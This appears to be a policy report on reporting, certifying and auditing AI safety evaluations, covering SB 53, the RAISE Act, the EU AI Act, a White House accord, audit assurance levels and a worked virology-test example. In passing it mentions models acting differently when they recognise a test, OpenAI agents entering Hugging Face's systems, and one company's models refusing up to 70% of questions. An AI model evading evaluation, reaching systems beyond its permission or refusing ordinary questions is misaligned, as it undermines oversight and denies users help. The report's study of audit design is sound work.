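Batzner and colleagues list 27 organisations as sources of the results in their collection. Google DeepMind accounts for 108 results, ByteDance's research group for 261 and Amazon's for 16, together less than 0.2% of the total. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although their models are among the most frequently tested.

The three companies may not have submitted even these few results themselves. The source listed for a result is the organisation that published it, but volunteers may have copied it from a public leaderboard. Ghosh and colleagues found 27 GPT-5 results from the model's developer and 186 from outside parties, but they don't report who uploaded those either.

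The EvalEval Coalition is trying to get developers to take part directly. Its page *Get a verified checkmark* promises a mark next to results that an organisation submits through its own Hugging Face account. The page invites all developers and evaluators to submit results but names none that have. The coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards* also asks developers to supply missing settings and report errors.

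Another incentive is that contributors can post some results to a model's public page on Hugging Face. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, the software for this currently supports four benchmarks, checks whether the page already has a different score, and asks the contributor to approve every submission. But the model's developer can hide results on its own page, so an unfavourable score may be visible only in the full collection.

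Much of the remaining work falls to the schema's maintainers. The July summary lists 79 open comments and no resolved ones. Some are trivial, and the maintainers may have only just started on them, but others concern basic matters such as what identifies a test run. The project also had to reconcile several versions of its instructions. The IFC alliance had trouble getting similar maintenance done.

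Volunteers can collect what developers have published, but they can't recover a temperature setting that a company never disclosed. The checkmark only confirms which account a result came from, so a developer could earn it for every favourable result while keeping the others private.

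## Who could certify and require a common format for AI safety evidence

Governments can require AI developers to disclose more than they publish voluntarily, just as Singapore required architects to submit IFC models. California and the EU already require developers of the most advanced models to report on safety, and New York will do so from January 2027. Six companies have also promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. But the required reports are mostly prose, and it is still unclear who would vouch for the tests behind them.

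### Reports that developers must make

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, creates four duties for AI developers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer must publish its safety framework, post a report before it releases a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

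When the largest developers report on a new model, they must summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state whether third-party evaluators took part. According to another law firm, ZwillGen, publishing a system card or model card can satisfy this requirement. Developers already write these cards, often as long PDFs, so they can comply without producing any record that software could compare with another company's. They can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

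The assessments that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services cover their internal use of their models, including models they may not have released. Developers send them every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The text of the act, on the law firm Sidley's website, specifies that developers submit them confidentially and in summary form.

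Incident reports are simpler. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they must include the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The public can't request these reports, but the state must start publishing anonymised annual summaries by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

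SB 53 also forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives them a reason to report honestly, which a file format cannot do. But a developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately would not violate this rule.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents to the state within 72 hours.

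The EU's AI Act goes further on testing. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to do so. Companies can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice, which asks them to send the AI Office a safety report on each model. Their evaluations must also be reproducible, which is hard unless they record the settings that most public records lack.

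| Source of the duty | What the developer delivers | Who receives it | Form or deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, new models | Risk assessments and results, in summary | The public | A model card is enough |
| SB 53, internal use | Summaries of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months |
| SB 53, incidents | Date, nature and link to a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days or 24 hours |
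| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plan and incident reports | The public and the state | 72 hours for incidents |
| EU code of practice | Safety report, including evaluations | AI Office | Written report for each model |

None of these duties specifies a machine-readable format for test results. California may have an easy way to introduce one, because SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up the mechanism for developers to submit their summaries. The Office could perhaps ask for a few labelled fields along with the prose. Incident reports would be a good place to start, since they contain only a few facts and the state already has to combine them every year.

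### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, although later statements name SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord's four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It is voluntary, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes a description of it as "morally binding".

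The accord contained no dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those deadlines.

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
| --- | --- |
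| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan and schedule for technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum internal standards for the controls and, if possible, convened independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

It will be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, but the deadlines don't specify what the auditor must examine, who can read the report or, as Stan notes, when the audit must be finished. The controls are fairly specific. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is a sensible thing to audit, given how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But "minimum internal standards" may mean that each company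 writes its own, in which case six auditors could check different things and describe them differently.

President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board or the task force could ask the companies to use a common report format. The companies could refuse, but that would be awkward because they have already agreed to be audited.

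### Who is writing the guidance

The US government's main technical body for AI safety evidence is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the national standards institute. In early 2026, CAISI released for public comment a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models.

NIST has also started running tests. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes AITE, a programme launched in August. Organisations can submit private datasets to find out how leading models perform on them, and developers can submit models to compare them with competitors'. NIST supplies common scoring methods and keeps the test data out of reach of anyone training a model. Having one neutral body run every test in the same way on unseen questions solves several problems. However, AITE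 has begun with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

Ten governments coordinate their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as building on AI 800-2, with more specific advice for third-party evaluators.

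The advice on comparing models is the most useful part for a common format. The network says evaluators should always score answers the same way, but how they obtain the answers depends on the purpose of the test. Someone comparing two models for a customer service job might give both the same prompt. Someone testing whether models can do something dangerous should look for the prompt that gets the best performance from each model, even if the prompts differ. The evaluator should then document every change to the prompt and how it affected the results, which requires more than a single prompt field in the record.

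The document covers only existing automated tests, not how to interpret their results. It also leaves out attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether access to a model helps people do harmful tasks. Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from the kinds of tests it leaves out. The network plans to cover agents next.

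The network may not be able to own a schema for everybody. China is not a member, although Chinese developers publish many of the most widely used open models. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". Those are reasonable aims for a US agency, but a Chinese company asked to adopt the network's schema would probably not regard its owner as neutral.

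ISO's main contribution is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. Certification shows that a company has procedures for handling AI risks, but not how a particular model performed on a test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working on standards for the AI Act's "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are in a different part.

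*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposed a separate EU body for those models. This body would update its evaluation standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months, vet outside evaluators, and check evaluation methods and results. An annual update would suit AI much better than the five or six years between ISO editions of IFC. But the same body would both write the rules and decide who may apply them, which is close to the arrangement Amor criticised at buildingSMART.

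The developers have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* says that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes emerging practice across the industry but states that it does not describe any single company's methods. The report can help someone design a test, but an auditor can't hold a company to it because no company has said which parts it follows.

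### How flexible a report template should be

In February 2026 the international network published the points its members agreed on. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they agreed evaluators should state a test's purpose, describe each test separately, estimate uncertainty and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. Members also agreed that report templates help, but they and the companies at their meeting did not reach consensus on how flexible the templates should be, because evaluations vary so much.

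A rigid template lets software compare reports and prevents evaluators from quietly leaving out an awkward section. But a template designed for multiple-choice tests has no place to record what an agent did over six hours, and evaluators required to use it will either leave most of it blank or invent something. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could also encourage companies to game them. It points evaluators to a template produced by CAISI but insists that any template must stay flexible.

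A small set of compulsory items would probably satisfy most people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists good candidates: the version of the system, the environment it ran in, the task, how the evaluator tried to get the best performance, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. The first five could be labelled fields. The assumptions need prose because someone has to argue for them, for example that a model that fails a virology quiz couldn't help someone work with a virus.

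The core should also include uncertainty. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores expected on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers may be no better. Anyone with the score and the number of questions can calculate this interval, but many published results omit the number of questions.

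One attempt to settle which fields everyone should report is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. This lets them change their minds without giving in to a senior colleague. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the study, called Evals-consensus, which draws on people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. Its organisers registered the method in advance, which makes it harder to redefine "consensus" after seeing the answers. Ghosh and colleagues were feeding the results of their review of evaluation practices into a Delphi study, apparently the same one, which was still under way when they wrote.

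Agreement among experts would help a standards body decide which fields to require, but it wouldn't bind companies. A developer's employee can agree that everyone should publish their test settings even if the company's legal department objects.

Even a good template would miss some of the evidence that matters. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) found that people in industry rely heavily on internal safety tests, which their companies rarely share. They keep changing these tests in response to user logs and to what staff discover when they attack their own models. These changes help them find new problems but make it harder to compare this month's model with last month's. A common format could at least give each version of a test its own identifier.

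### Four different certificates

A certifier could check the file, the test procedure, the evaluator or the developer's safety claim. People can easily confuse these checks, because a company that passes any one of them can put a certification logo on its website.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scored 42% on a test of virology skills and concludes that the model is safe to release. Certifying the file that records this result means checking that it has the required fields and that the values make sense. Software can do this in a second, as Every Eval Ever's validator and buildingSMART's checker already do. The schema owner can reasonably run this service itself, since the results don't depend on anyone's judgement.

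To certify the procedure, somebody has to check how the developer ran the test, including whether the model had enough time and the right tools, and whether the software marked the answers correctly. The network recommends comparing automatic marks with human judgements on a sample of answers. AI 800-2 and the network's guidance could become the standard for such a check, at least for simple benchmark tests, but both are written as advice. A certifier would need to turn sentences such as "evaluators should consider contamination risk" into requirements that a test can pass or fail.

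Certifying an evaluator means checking that it is competent and independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, published a standard for this, AEF-1. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founders include METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is far too weak. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation group funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman is a harsh critic,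 but the gaps he lists are easy to recognise in a field where people often move between companies and evaluators.

One of his objections is that an evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. This is hard to fix with any rule about money, but a regulator could weaken the incentive by requiring companies to admit any accredited evaluator. Using several evaluators would also help. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several and to let them explain where they disagree. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

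The fourth certificate, which is the one most people want, is an independent party's statement that the developer's safety claim is justified. Issuing it requires judgement about the threat, the test, the safeguards and the company. The Singapore Consensus cites research suggesting that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, a competent evaluator could follow a good procedure, produce a perfect file and still reach the wrong conclusion.

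### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 with contributors from more than twenty organisations, is the most detailed proposal for checking safety claims. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. They would assess deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also check whether the company does what it promises, and whether that meets regulations and good industry practice.

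The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | More reliance on information from the company; mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, wider look at the organisation | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
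| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a broader range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels would fix one of the main weaknesses of IFC certificates, which gave customers a logo but little idea of how hard the test had been. A company that claimed to have passed an audit would have to say at which level. The table also shows how far auditors are from being able to catch a company determined to deceive them. If the six signatories of the White House accord hire auditors this month, AAL-1 is probably a realistic expectation for the first round.

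Another good idea in the proposal is that each audit finding should list the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they change. A structured record would make this practical. If the finding names a model version and a set of safeguards, software can warn customers on the day the developer changes either one, whereas a PDF would still describe the model as safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the firms that audit US public companies. This body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also proposes waiting periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors, which would cover the job offer in Bak-Coleman's story, and calls for alternatives to having the audited company pay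 for its own audit.

Some of the contributors work for METR, Transluce and AVERI, which are founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, so they are proposing more of the work their own organizations do. They may well be right, and they know the work best, but their stake in the outcome is a good reason to give somebody else control of accreditation. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

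Governments could create demand for audits without passing a general law. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends requiring audits in public purchasing, especially for health and defence, much as Senate Properties put IFC into its contracts. A more general requirement may also be coming, since California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. But auditors are scarce, so if every government required an AAL-2 audit next year, companies would have to wait or hire auditors who can't do the job.

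Auditors also lack a common set of criteria. In interviews for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), practitioners described internal standards that were often specific to one project, and some organisations had no central team deciding what staff should document. An outside auditor can check a company against its own rules, but the result won't be comparable with results from other companies.

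### What competitors have shared voluntarily

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results in August. They relaxed some of the safeguards around the models and ran the tests through the ordinary programming interfaces, so neither company needed the other's weights.

The results were informative, partly because the companies test for different things. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some of its tests for made-up facts. A model that refuses so many questions makes few false statements but isn't much help. The exercise did not produce a common scale, since each company used its own tests, but it showed that two close competitors can exchange this kind of evidence without a regulator forcing them to.

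Members of the Frontier Model Forum also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. This is more like banks warning each other about fraud than architects exchanging building models. The agreement helps members protect themselves, but outsiders can't see what they exchange.

Confidentiality is the most obvious limit on sharing. A detailed test result can reveal how a company trains its models or when it plans to release one. Some results are also dangerous to publish. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to the developer who needs to fix them, so ISED recommends sending such findings securely to the developer or a government institute.

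Competition law is another complication, because companies generally must not coordinate prices or release plans with rivals. A private meeting about unreleased models could easily stray into both. A competition authority might see an agreement to delay a release because of a bad test result as an agreement to restrict supply. Companies can avoid much of this risk by publishing the results, so that everyone gets them at the same time, or by passing them through an independent body that shares only what the others need for safety.

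*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their private tests to third parties, who would run them on many companies' models and distribute the results while keeping the questions secret. It suggests that, until such organisations exist, companies agree on how to run public benchmarks and sign a joint report. The joint report seems fairly easy to arrange and would have prevented the confusion over LLaMA's two MMLU scores, but it would cover only tests that companies are already happy to publish.

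### Illustration: a virology test from developer to regulator

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model on 200 secret questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards if the model could score 50% or more. The model gets 84 questions right, or 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 49%. The developer concludes that the model doesn't need the extra safeguards.

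It then prepares one record with three levels of access. The developer keeps some items, and other people get only a hash of the file, which serves as its fingerprint.

| Part of the record | Public | Auditor | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version, test date, who ran the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score, number of questions, threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts, tools and safeguards during the test | Summary | Yes | Yes |
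| Questions, the model's answers and the marks | Fingerprint | Yes, at the developer's offices | Fingerprint, with the file on request |
| Model weights | Fingerprint | Can test the model and recompute the fingerprint on site | Fingerprint |
| Audit report | Redacted | Writes it | Full |

The developer sends the fingerprints to the regulator on the day of the test, before the auditor arrives. If somebody later changes a single mark in a file, the file will no longer match its fingerprint. The developer also adds a long, secret random number to the file of questions before computing its fingerprint, so outsiders can't use the fingerprint to check guesses about the file's contents.

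A member of the public can recalculate the confidence interval and see that 49% is just below the threshold. That is a reason for caution, but they cannot tell whether the questions were good or whether the developer marked them fairly.

The auditor can catch marking errors by re-marking a random sample of answers. Suppose the developer marked ten correct answers as wrong. The true score is then 94 out of 200, or 47%, and the interval runs from 40% to 54%, which includes the threshold. If the auditor re-marks 20 answers, the chance of catching at least one of the ten errors is about 66%. With 60 answers it is about 97%. For a test this short the auditor might as well re-mark all 200, but sampling is much more useful when the test has 10,000 questions or only an expensive expert can mark the answers.

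The auditor also recomputes the fingerprint of the weights to confirm that this is the model the developer tested, then tries to get better answers out of it. With a better prompt and more time to reason, the model scores 55%. The developer's record may have been accurate, but its conclusion was wrong, and checking the file would not have revealed that. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the related point in its title that giving an auditor access is useful only if the auditor then does this kind of work.

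The regulator reads the full report and compares the auditor's fingerprints with the ones it received on the day of the test. It can check that the auditor is accredited and has no stake in the company. It probably can't judge the virology itself, so it either relies on the auditor or asks a government institute to repeat part of the test. Since the audited score is above the developer's own threshold, the regulator can ask why the extra safeguards aren't in place. Under a law like SB 53, the developer could face a large fine for a false answer.

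A developer could pass all of these checks by running the test five times with different settings and sending the regulator fingerprints of only the lowest result. Registering the test before running it would make this harder, because the regulator would then expect one result for each registered test. The developer could still do a few trial runs in secret, and to rule that out, an auditor would need reliable logs of everything the company's computers had done. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves that degree of certainty for AAL-4.
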